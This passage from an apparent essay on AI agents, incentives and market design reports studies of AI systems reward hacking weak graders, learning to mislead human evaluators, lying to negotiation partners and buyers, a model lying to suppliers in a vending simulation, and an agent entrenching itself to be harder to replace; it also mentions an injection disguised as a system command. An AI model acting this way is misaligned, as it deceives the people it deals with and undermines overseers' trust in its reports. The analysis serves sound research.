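In these experiments, the developers fixed how often to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the auditor also responds to rewards. Suppose a model gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 if caught. It does equally well by cheating or being honest when the auditor checks a quarter of its answers. If the penalty rises to 10, checking a tenth has the same effect. But an auditor that gains 10 for each cheat caught and loses 1 for each check will check only if at least one answer in ten is dishonest. In equilibrium, 90 percent of answers are honest under either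 penalty, and the heavier penalty only reduces the checking. Agarwal and colleagues note that such an equilibrium is generally unstable, so they adjusted both sides' rewards during training. This reduced false answers in a programming task by up to 52 percent.

### How far does the comparison with regulation hold?

The trusted score comes from two models that learned from preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a test against human choices, these models agreed with people on 70.6 and 77.3 percent of pairs. Wang and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on pairs labelled by the trusted score, not by people. The capture index therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the trusted score, even where the proxy is closer to what people want. If both scores overrate the same kind of answer, the index counts the resulting gain as real.

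The outside judges reduce this worry, but they are models too. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias cannot make one score fall while another rises, though a judge whose errors change with the model's style could. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that the instructions given to a judge can also decide the result. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they had a list of criteria and the original when they did not.

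The models that Wang and colleagues trained were far smaller than those that firms use as agents, but Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence from larger ones. They trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak grader scoring their answers. At the first checkpoint, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected about 39 percent of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

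The experiment also had no customer or rival who could lose anything, so nobody gave up the reward points that the model gained. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the rent "mostly a transfer" because quality did not fall. People can still be harmed when they rely on the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Training for persuasion similarly taught the courtroom prosecutors to invent evidence.

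A low capture index does not show that an agent created value, either. Suppose developers train selling agents on an estimate of profit and use actual profit as the trusted score. If the drink sellers in the earlier example fix prices and raise their profit from 60 to 80, and the estimate also rises by 20, their capture index is 0 even though customers lose 50. The index would reflect that loss only if the trusted score counted it, as a reward based on an agent's contribution to everyone affected would.

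## Can a reward pay an agent only for what it adds?

If someone can estimate how everyone would have fared without an agent, they can reward it only for what it adds. An agent's marginal contribution is welfare with the agent minus welfare without it. If an agent receives exactly this amount as its reward, it cannot gain by taking value from others, because every loss it causes is subtracted from its reward. Economists designed auctions around this principle between 1961 and 1973, and computer scientists later adapted it to train groups of learning programs.

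### An auction that charges for lost opportunities

Suppose three agents bid for an item that costs nothing to supply. Their principals value it at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder gets it. If that bidder had stayed away, the item would have gone to the principal who values it at 65. Winning therefore costs the others 65, and under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, the winner pays that amount. For any agent,

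payment = best total for the others without the agent − total for the others with it

where the totals leave out payments. The winner pays 65 − 0 = 65 and keeps 25. Welfare is 90 with the winner and 65 without it, so the winner keeps exactly what it adds. The losing bidders pay nothing, because the item would have gone to the same principal without them.

VCG also removes the reason to lie, because an agent's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. If the agent whose principal values the item at 90 bids only 60, it loses the item and misses the gain of 25. If the agent whose principal values it at 65 bids 100, it wins, pays 90 and ends up 25 worse off. In general, an agent's gain equals total welfare minus the best total without the agent. The agent's bid cannot change that second total, so the agent can gain only by raising welfare.

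Under a contribution rule, an agent that only replaces another earns nothing. If a fourth bidder also valued the item at 90, the winner would pay 90 and gain nothing. In the earlier example, a competitor won a customer with an uninformative advertisement, earning 15 while the old supplier lost 20. Under the rule, the competitor would owe 20 and lose 5 overall, which equals the loss in welfare.

The winner's payment covers the others' losses as a group, but does not compensate each person. Without the winner, the person who bid 65 would have bought the item for 40 and gained 25. With the winner, that bidder gets nothing and the seller receives 65 instead of 40, so the seller gains the 25 that the bidder loses.

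Language models do not always bid their true value, even though that is the best strategy in theory. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a VCG-style auction 30 times with each of two models. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its true value every time, while the other came close but matched it exactly in only 3.3 percent of trials. Such small errors do not change the winner when the bidders' values are far apart, but they could when the values are close.

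### Rewards for agents that learn together

Wolpert and Tumer's work on groups of learning agents, published around 2001, led to a version of the same idea for training, the difference reward:

D = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

z stands for everyone's actions, and G measures how well the whole group does. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action of i's that raises D raises G by the same amount.

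The two sellers from the earlier example can improve their products or attack each other. Their combined profit is 12 if both improve, 9 if one attacks and 6 if both attack. If one seller improves, the other can raise its own profit by 2 by attacking. But if improving is the default, the other seller's difference reward is 9 − 12 = −3 for attacking and 0 for improving. If attacking is the default, the reward is 0 for attacking and 3 for improving. The reward for improving is 3 higher with either default, whether the rival improves or attacks.

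Developers can instead use a shared team reward, which gives every agent G. The sellers then compare 12 with 9, so the incentive is the same, but each agent's reward also depends on everyone else's luck. Suppose a hundred agents each add 0 or 2 to the total with equal probability. The total then typically varies by about 10 between attempts, so an agent can't easily tell that a better action of its own added 1. Subtracting the total that would have resulted without that action removes much of this noise.

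Another option is to add a weight on other people's payoffs:

reward = own gain + w × gain of everyone else

When the seller attacks, it gains 2 and its rival loses 5, so attacking increases the seller's reward only if w is below 0.4. If an action gains the agent 9 and others lose 10, it increases the agent's reward whenever w is below 0.9. Any weight below 1 rewards some destructive actions, and any weight above 1 rewards some wasteful sacrifices. For instance, if w is 1.2, an agent would give up 10 to give others 9. If w is exactly 1, the reward is the same as the team reward.

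None of these rewards protects people whom G leaves out. When the drink sellers fixed their price at $3, their combined profit rose from 60 to 80 while customers lost 50. A team reward that covered only the sellers would train them to form the cartel.

### When language models share one reward

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies a setting in which models can steal business from one another during training. Several models answer the same question, a program called a router picks one answer to send, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Under "winner-take-all" training, only the model whose answer the router picked gets the reward. In the paper's example, the router picks the first of two models 80 percent of the time.

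| Who is right | First model's average reward under winner-take-all | What the first model contributes | What it takes from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only the first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the winner-take-all reward equals the model's contribution plus what it takes from the other model. When both models are right, the first earns 0.8 for being chosen, although the user would have gotten a correct answer without it.

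Ben-Gal and Tong proved the corresponding result for training. Winner-take-all pushes each model to maximise its own reward from being selected, and the resulting error equals that model's effect on its competitors' rewards. They also simulated eight small systems whose training updates they could calculate exactly, and winner-take-all ended with a worse result than a shared reward in all eight.

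They also proved that a contribution reward produces the same average training update as a shared reward if the amount it subtracts does not depend on the agent's own answer. Its possible advantage is lower noise, which matters more in larger teams. For one role they tested, a contribution estimate before training had 41 percent as much noise as the shared reward with three models and 9 percent as much with nine.

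They then trained teams of nine small Llama models on school mathematics problems. Models that learned from their own estimated contribution did better than copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three learning rates in the main test, 4 of 10 copies trained on the shared reward became clearly less accurate than the untrained model, while none of the copies trained on their estimated contribution did.

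The contribution copies also beat winner-take-all copies in 21 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. In this experiment the router picked answers at random, so no model could take rewards from others by getting itself chosen more often. The main test therefore shows that contribution rewards can reduce noise, but gives little evidence about whether they prevent capture in a trained language model.

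Estimating a contribution can also add noise. To estimate what would have happened without one model, a developer needs to know how the other models' answers would have scored, but a confident router rarely picks some of those models, so there are few scores to go on. In an earlier test with a learned router, one contribution estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy afterwards. With teams of three, training on contributions gave no clear benefit.

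A model's contribution depends on who else is in the team. If two models can each solve a problem alone, removing either changes nothing, so each contributes 0 even though together they are worth 1. If a planner and a programmer can solve it only together, each contributes 1, and their contributions add up to 2. The Shapley value averages a model's contribution over every order in which the models could join the team, which gives each model a half in both cases.

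*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training teams of language models on such averages. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines them with a team reward and a check that each step is valid. It reports average improvements of 23.66 percent over single agents and 14.05 percent over earlier team methods on four question-answering benchmarks.

Calculating a Shapley value exactly takes a very large number of comparisons in a big team, so some researchers use substitutes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a language model reads the team's conversation and assigns credit. That credit is another proxy reward, so agents might learn to sound useful to the model. The teams in these experiments also share a goal, so assigning credit better within the team doesn't necessarily help a customer or rival outside it.

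### Deficits, hidden values and bad defaults

In a market, paying every agent its contribution can cost more than the trade is worth. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. The buyer pays the 40 that the seller loses by giving up the item, and the seller receives the 100 that the buyer gets from having it. Each gains 60, because neither could trade without the other. But the trade creates only 60 in total, so someone else has to supply the other 60.

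Charging each side a fixed fee of 30 would balance the budget here. But if the buyer valued the item at only 55, the trade would create 15 and VCG would leave each side a gain of 15. That is less than the fee, so both would stay away and the trade would be lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof shows that, with private limits, no voluntary scheme can avoid this problem without a subsidy. The problem concerns money, so it does not affect rewards inside a training run, where a developer can give two agents 60 points each without having to fund them.

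Like VCG, training does need accurate information about what other people gain and lose. In the earlier example of the misleading description, the sale destroyed 10 in value. If the description had convinced the buyer that the item was worth 60, a welfare measure based on his opinion would have recorded a gain of 20, and a contribution reward calculated from that measure would have rewarded the agent for the lie.

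Payments can also go wrong because the party offering them does not know how the agent will respond. Suppose a driver saves 2 by skipping maintenance that would save an insurer 5. A discount of 3 for doing the maintenance leaves the driver better off by 1 and the insurer by 2, but the insurer has to discover what discount works. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses payments of this kind when both sides are still learning. The party offering the payments first experiments to find out which ones change the agent's behaviour, then uses those to steer the agent. If the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough, the two sides' average welfare approaches the best possible level over time. The model includes only the welfare of these two sides, so a third party could still lose.

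The default has to be chosen as carefully as the welfare measure. Suppose a purchasing agent saves its firm 10 a month compared with the old ordering system, then lets the old system decay until switching back would cost another 60. If the firm measures the agent's contribution against switching back today, the figure rises from 10 to 70 because the agent has made itself harder to replace, although nobody is better off. To avoid rewarding this, the firm has to compare current results with what would have happened if the agent had never started. That is much harder to estimate after a year than after one decision.

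VCG also fails against collusion, even though no agent can profit by lying alone. If the bidder at 65 agrees to bid nothing, the bidder at 90 pays 40 instead of 65 and can share the saving of 25 with the other bidder. The item still goes to the principal who values it most, so welfare is unchanged, but the seller receives 25 less.

### Advertisements inside an answer

VCG has a practical use in chatbot advertising, because promoting one firm can make an answer worse for the user and for other advertisers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, simulated a food-court assistant that recommends a burger restaurant and a Thai restaurant. The operator sets how strongly the assistant promotes each restaurant, from 0 to 4. A DeepSeek model writes the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scores each answer's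 value to each restaurant and to the user. Welfare is the sum of the three scores.

In the main example, a health-conscious professional asks for a lunch recommendation. Promoting both restaurants as strongly as possible produced a disjointed answer that praised the burger restaurant for nourishing "both body and mind", and welfare was 152.3. Setting both promotion strengths to 2 produced a more coherent comparison and raised welfare to 207.5. The user's score rose from 45.7 to 73.2.

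That 36 percent improvement comes from comparing single answers to one customer. Averaged over many answers to five kinds of customer, the moderate setting scored 187.8 and the maximum setting 186.0, a difference of about 1 percent. In a similar test with generated pictures, the strongest promotion of both brands gave the highest average welfare. Heavy promotion can evidently spoil an answer, but these averages are little evidence that it usually does much damage in this simulation.

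Under the payment rule, each restaurant should pay the amount by which its promotion lowers the best total for the user and the other restaurant. In the main text, Liu and colleagues calculate the total without the promotion but still include the restaurant's own value, so the restaurant could reduce its bill by understating that value. Their appendix correctly leaves that value out.

The argument for honest reporting also works only if the user counts among "the others". Suppose stronger promotion is worth 10 to a restaurant but leaves the user worse off by 15. If the user counts, the restaurant owes 15 for the stronger promotion and prefers the milder answer. If only advertisers count, the restaurant owes nothing for the user's loss.

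The default is also flawed. Strength 0 is supposed to mean that a restaurant is absent, but in the experiment the assistant was told to give it a "minimal presence". The burger restaurant scored about 45 on average when its strength was 0 and its rival's was 4. Comparing another answer with the strength-0 answer therefore does not measure what the restaurant's participation adds.

Even with the payments corrected, a restaurant can gain from lying if the operator fails to find the best setting. Liu and colleagues proved that this gain cannot exceed the welfare lost through the imperfect search. They did not test this with advertisers that could gain from lying, since GPT-4o mini supplied the values.

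The result also depends on the weights the operator chooses. With the user's score at a fifth of its normal weight, the best setting was maximum promotion for both restaurants. An operator funded by advertisers may be tempted to choose such a low weight, and the restaurants would then pay too little for the harm they do to users.

### Would anyone hire an agent that serves everybody?

The main objection to contribution rewards is that a principal wants a loyal agent. In the sale with a cost of 40 and a value of 100, an agent that maximises welfare has no preference between prices of 50 and 80, although the seller who employs it would earn 30 more at the higher price. The agent therefore has no reason to resist a buyer's agent that pushes for a low price.

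*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) measured a similar disadvantage in a game where two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the stronger rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand, so the two exchange messages before submitting their demands. If all the coins go to the agent that values them more, the two earn 100 together, or 50 each on average. If both demand everything, they get five coins each and earn 55 together.

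Piche and colleagues trained some small Qwen models on their own reward, some on the sum of both agents' rewards, and others with Advantage Alignment. This method rewards an agent for helping its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good, and for hurting its partner when they have been bad. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named at the start of each row.

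| Agent's training | Against an own-reward agent | Against a summed-reward agent | Against an Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Two summed-reward agents come close to the best possible result. But if only one principal switches from an own-reward agent to a summed-reward agent, and its opponent keeps an own-reward agent, the principal's result falls from 27.5 to 17.5 while the opponent's rises from 27.5 to 50.6. The summed-reward agent raises the total by 13.1, which is what it is rewarded for, but leaves its own principal worse off.

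Advantage Alignment gives up only 1.3 against an own-reward agent, and it is the best of the three choices against another Advantage Alignment agent. A principal could therefore choose it out of self-interest if enough other principals did the same. But the method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and an attempt with a different family of models failed. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing firms may not want to share.

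There are other reasons to prefer loyalty. An agent usually knows far more about its principal's needs than about a stranger's, so its estimate of everyone's welfare may be poor. Someone who delegates a sale also has not authorized the agent to give away their money whenever it judges that another person would benefit more. Loyal agents on both sides can still create value. In the negotiation experiments, strong models pursuing their own side's gain reached nearly all the worthwhile deals.

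An agent that is loyal to its own side without limits can deceive the other side, though. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent on its own reward against OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, the agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort, accepted such claims and gave up coins that were worth more to its own side. The deception reduced the joint surplus as well as changing how it was divided.

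A middle course is to let the agent pursue its principal's gain but forbid deception and coercion. Someone who understands a deal and is free to refuse it will normally accept only if it leaves him better off than no deal. In the example, the seller's agent can still push the price up towards 100, but it cannot lie to sell the buyer something worth 30 for 50. The ban on coercion also rules out payments that one seller makes only because another threatens to attack its business. The agent may still capture most of the surplus, but it has to leave some for the other side.

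These limits also require less information than a contribution reward. An auditor can catch a false claim about a product by checking the product's records, whereas a contribution reward requires estimating what the product is worth to each buyer. Developers can enforce the limits in training by penalizing misleading tactics, as in the courtroom experiment. An agent can keep its reservation price secret and still be honest, but claiming a false one is harder to judge, because some negotiators expect such bluffs and others rely on what they are told.

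Limits on how an agent treats its trading partner do not protect people outside the deal. Two sellers can form a cartel openly, honestly and without threats, and their customers will still pay higher prices. A polluting factory can deal fairly with every buyer while harming people downstream. So an agent's duties to third parties must include some limits on harm as well as on dishonesty.

AI companies' published rules for their models combine loyalty with limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should help both those it works for and society at large, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. It compares Claude to a person who has good personal values and is extremely good at their job. Under these rules, Claude could bargain hard on a principal's behalf but could not invent a price quote from a rival supplier.

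The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats third parties partly as a danger to the principal. For example, hidden instructions on a website might lead the assistant to pursue the wrong goal. OpenAI's remedy is a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. An agent that follows it should not reveal its limits to an opponent who disguises a question as a system command, as one entry in the MIT-led competition did. The chain of command does not by itself determine how the agent should treat that opponent. The Spec also has root-level rules on some matters, which developers and users cannot override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

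The companies write these rules themselves, and critics question how much authority they deserve. An essay in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's constitution leaves ultimate authority with Anthropic and says too little about what its hierarchy means for developers and users. Third parties, such as a supplier on the other side of a negotiation, have even less influence over the rules.

Published rules also do not guarantee good conduct. The current online edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals, even though the document is central to training. In September 2026, eight months after the constitution's January version, Claude Opus 5.5 was still lying to suppliers and refusing refunds in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

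## Can market rules make capture unprofitable?

Market rules can make some capture unprofitable, mainly capture through lies that a buyer can easily check afterwards. A platform or regulator usually can't retrain the agents in a market or rewrite their instructions, so it can't give them a contribution reward. It can still set the penalty for false claims and decide what information buyers see and which agents may take part.

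### Staking money on a claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested the first option with TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace. AI agents play ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Each seller chooses whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying. The platform fixes the price for each advertised quality, so sellers cannot compete on price.

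In one version of the market, buyers have only the ratings to go on. In the other, a seller can also attach a guarantee and stake money on its claim. A buyer who receives something worse than advertised can challenge the guarantee for a fee of $1 and collect the stake. For each item sold,

seller's profit = price of advertised quality − cost of true quality − stake lost

buyer's gain = value of true quality − price of advertised quality + (stake won − challenge fee)

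where the terms for the stake and the fee apply only after a successful challenge.

A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2 to make, sells for $3 and is worth $4 to the buyer. The stake on a claim of high quality is $8.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | 4 | 4 | 8 |
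| Low quality, advertised honestly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality advertised as high, no successful challenge | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Low quality advertised as high, successful challenge | −2 | 3 | 1 |

If the seller would otherwise have sold the same low-quality item honestly, the lie only transfers 5 from the buyer to the seller. If the seller would otherwise have made a high-quality item, the lie earns the seller 2 more but costs the buyer 8, reducing total value by 6.

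Lying is more profitable than honesty until buyers successfully challenge a little more than half of false claims, assuming stakes don't use up the production budget. Sellers have $18 a round to spend on production, enough for nine low-quality items, or for four high-quality items and one low-quality one. If a false claim loses its stake with probability p, it earns 6 − 8p on average, so nine false listings earn 54 − 72p, while the honest mixture earns 17. The threshold would be only a quarter if we compared one false claim with one honest high-quality sale, which earns 4, but that ignores how many more low-quality items the budget can buy. Buyers have good reason to challenge often enough, since a cheated buyer pays 1 to challenge and collects 8.

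### What the simulated sellers did

All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. In some runs, they put sellers under financial pressure with a message about higher platform fees, competitors' price cuts, or an $8,400 loan payment due in a week when the account held only $2,100. The table gives averages per run.

| Pressure | Rule | False sales | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
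|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ratings only | 45.8 | $1,234 | $776 |
| None | Ratings and guarantees | 14.0 | $1,625 | $1,485 |
| Platform fees | Ratings only | 7.4 | $1,506 | $1,432 |
| Platform fees | Ratings and guarantees | 0.0 | $1,584 | $1,584 |
| Price war | Ratings only | 9.8 | $1,449 | $1,351 |
| Price war | Ratings and guarantees | 8.0 | $1,530 | $1,450 |
| Debt | Ratings only | 9.6 | $1,543 | $1,447 |
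| Debt | Ratings and guarantees | 1.0 | $1,575 | $1,565 |

Without pressure, guarantees cut false sales from 13 to 3 percent of all sales, and the combined gain of buyers and sellers rose by 55 percent. Fewer lies can explain only part of that rise. There were about 32 fewer false sales per run but 149 more honest sales of high-quality items, because sellers used about 92 percent of their production budgets instead of 64 percent. Sellers may have used less of their budgets without guarantees because a seller with bad ratings could spend a round resetting its identity instead of listing anything.

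The published totals exactly match a market in which no buyer ever won a challenge. The 14 remaining false sales earned $84, or $6 each, which is the profit on an unpunished lie. Either the sellers attached no guarantee to those items or the buyers did not challenge them.

Sellers who lied would have profited most by not offering a guarantee, because every item on sale sold with or without one. Bad ratings did not reduce sales either, so the experiment is a poor test of reputation. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller that cared only about profit would always have lied when the market had ratings but no guarantees. GPT-4o sellers lied much less than that, and a model that calculates better might lie more, whether or not guarantees were available.

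The size of the problem under ratings alone is also uncertain. The study's analysis of sellers' intentions gives 131.6 false listings per run for a market with ratings only, nearly three times the number in the table.

Under pressure, guarantees almost eliminated false sales in the fee and debt scenarios but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens guarantees by reducing the profit on honest goods. But prices in the simulation never changed, so the sellers only read about a price war. The table also can't show whether pressure made sellers less honest, because only sellers in the pressure runs could exchange messages. With pressure and messages, guarantees raised the combined gain by only 5 to 8 percent.

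*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from human buyers. In an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales, AI sellers deceived buyers, and staked claims limited the deception.

Nobody seems to have repeated TruthMarketTwin with a newer model. The closest test is *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a market where experts diagnose and treat consumers' problems. Curing a serious problem costs the expert 6 and is worth 10 to the consumer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 but leaves the problem unsolved, so an expert who fraudulently provides it destroys 6 in total value compared with a cure.

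In the simulation, a liability rule that required experts to solve the consumer's problem brought every consumer into the market, even when consumers met an expert only once. Experts that weren't instructed to care about consumers still overcharged when they could, but overcharging only moves money from consumers to experts. The rule therefore stopped the fraud that destroyed value and left some of the capture. The simulation enforced the rule perfectly, whereas a real patient or client may be unable to prove negligence.

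Reputation had mixed effects in the same study. When consumers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, total income over 16 rounds rose from $234 to $322 if the experts had no stated objective. If the experts were told to maximise their own payoff, income fell from about $15 to $9.75 a round. Most experts in both groups still intended to cheat.

### Publishing what a product delivers

A seller who lies loses his stake after the sale, but reliable information beforehand could help buyers avoid many bad purchases. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a seller may reveal the truth voluntarily if buyers can check his statements at no cost after the sale. The seller can then stay silent or be vague, but he can't get away with lying.

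Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and only the seller knows how many are inside. If he says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So a seller with any apples does best by stating the exact number, even when it is low. Milgrom (1981) likewise found in *Good News and Bad News* that, in equilibrium, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

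The argument holds only if buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and AI buyers may not. When experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, the GPT-5.1 consumers still chose mainly by price. They could have worked out whom to trust by comparing profit margins, since an expert who earns more on one treatment has a reason to recommend it.

A platform can make this reasoning unnecessary by publishing the facts itself. Tang and colleagues propose that tool stores publish their records of what each tool returns, but they did not test the idea.

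*LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a market for language models with extra training for particular tasks. The market publishes verified measures of quality and also scores each seller on how closely its own report matches them. The expected penalty for a false report grows with the square of the error. For example, a seller that expects a result of 0.6 and reports 0.8 loses 0.04 on average. But a seller paid for each purchase may gain from exaggerating if the false report brings in enough buyers, so the penalty has to outweigh the gain from extra sales.

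Some qualities are hard to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot verify. Sometimes a seller can guarantee results instead of making a claim about quality. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but he can tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns protects him and costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one.

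AI could make such rules cheaper to run. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents reduce the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identities, which makes more market designs practical. Verified identities would also stop sellers from escaping bad ratings by starting again under a new name. But Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to create new problems, such as prices that are deliberately hard to compare.

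### Influencing the rules by releasing a model

A rule that affects who gets what is worth influencing. The importers in Krueger's study lobbied officials for licences. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how someone could influence a regulator without lobbying, by releasing an AI model that nobody ends up using.

In the example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them over a fixed sum. A regulator, who wants the sum divided as equally as possible, chooses among eight sets of rules. The sets differ in whether the bargainers know how impatient the other side is, whether they can exchange messages and whether there is a deadline. The regulator scores each set for fairness, with a maximum of 1.

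Alice and Bob at first have four models to choose from, and the regulator picks rules that allow messages and keep each side's impatience private. Alice then releases a fifth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the existing rules, she would use it and Bob would lose heavily, so the regulator switches to rules that ban messages and reveal each side's impatience, under which neither Alice nor Bob wants the new model.

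| Situation | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| After the release, old rules | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| After the release, new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Compared with before the release, Alice gains 0.03, Bob loses 0.04 and the total falls by 0.01. The release caused these losses. The regulator's choice was sensible, because once the model was available, both Alice and Bob were better off under the new rules than under the old ones.

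This is rent-seeking if Alice releases the model to change the rules. If developing and releasing it costs her 0.02, she still makes a net gain of 0.01, while total welfare falls by 0.03. Bob would be willing to spend up to 0.04 to stop her, and that spending would be wasted too.

Shapira and colleagues calculated what would happen in more than 50,000 such situations, using data from games between 13 language models, all released before 2026. Adding a model sometimes made one side better off and the other worse off, and in about a third of those cases neither side used the added model. When the regulator kept its old rules after a release, the outcome it cared about got worse about 40 percent of the time.

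These figures don't show how often a firm could profit from such a release, because the researchers added models mechanically and charged nothing for releasing them. The published formula for estimating payoffs adds one number for the rules and another for the pair of models, which would make the best choice of model the same under every set of rules. But the choices in the example change with the rules, so either the calculation included something more or the example needs checking.

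### Letting a mediator shape which agents people use

Most market rules apply to agents that people have already chosen. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator, such as a platform, should also influence which agents people choose, because when each person picks the best agent for themselves, the combination can be bad for all of them or waste much of the surplus.

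In one example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool increases the joint surplus by 0.24 but costs 0.91 to use. The second firm adopts it anyway because it also wins a larger share of the surplus. Its payoff rises from 3.85 to 3.90, while the first firm's falls from 4.62 to 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

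The case for the ban depends on what the 0.91 pays for. Madmon and Tennenholtz mean it to cover computing and engineering, which use up real resources. If it were all profit for the tool's vendor, it would be a transfer, and the ban would eliminate the 0.24 that the tool adds.

Two forms of mediation raised the two sides' combined payoff in data from bargaining between the same 13 models. The first limited both sides to Google's Gemini models and raised the payoff by about 11 percent, but only if the mediator also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model allowed, there was a second equilibrium in which the two sides did worse than with no restriction. In the second, the mediator recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to users who followed the recommendation. This raised the combined payoff by about 30 percent, with vouchers worth about a tenth of the original combined payoff.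 Both results assume that the mediator has good estimates of how every pair of models would perform.

A mediator with this role would have considerable power over who gains. Suppose two firms must choose between free-form messages and a structured format for their agents. If both choose free-form messages, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that the mediator can make free-form messages each firm's best choice, whatever the other does, by promising a bonus of 8 to a firm that chooses them when the other does not. Since both firms then choose free-form messages, the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

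The same promise would work equally well if attached to the structured format. The total is 8 in both cases, so the mediator's decision moves 2 from one firm to the other, and each firm would have reason to spend up to 2 to influence it. The mediator may also have interests of its own. A platform that sells AI models could present a ban on rival models as improving welfare, and the 11 percent gain from the Gemini restriction does not include what the excluded developers would lose.

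Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation and hurt people outside the bargain. They suggest that mediators explain their decisions, take into account affected outsiders such as tool providers, and in some settings intervene only if nobody loses. Under the last condition, the platform could not simply ban the price tool, because the second firm would lose 0.05. The first firm would have to compensate it from its gain of 0.72, and the tool's vendor might also need compensation.

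## What must a benchmark record to tell the two apart?

To tell value creation from value capture, a benchmark has to record six things: the gains and losses of everyone affected, the true quality of what agents sell, how the same market turns out without the agent, the resources agents spend on rivalry, how agents behave among other models as well as among copies of themselves, and what happens over a period long enough for trust and prices to change. Without these records, a platform that recommends agents to its users, as Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest, could recommend the ones that take the most from other people.

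### What goes wrong when a record is missing

If a benchmark records only one side's gain, a rule that creates value can get the same score as one that destroys it. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, simulated hotel bookings with two platform rules. One kept buyers' budgets and other private details hidden, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras into the basic package. When the seller was a program that maximised profit, the rules left buyers 44.0 better off on average and sellers 68.5 worse off, so welfare fell by 24.5. When the program instead forced in extras that cost more than they were worth to the buyer, the rules again left buyers 44.0 better off but sellers only 25.3 worse off, so welfare rose by 18.7.

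If a benchmark doesn't record true quality, selling something useless looks the same as selling something useful. Tang and colleagues could tell the difference because they had tested every data tool in advance.

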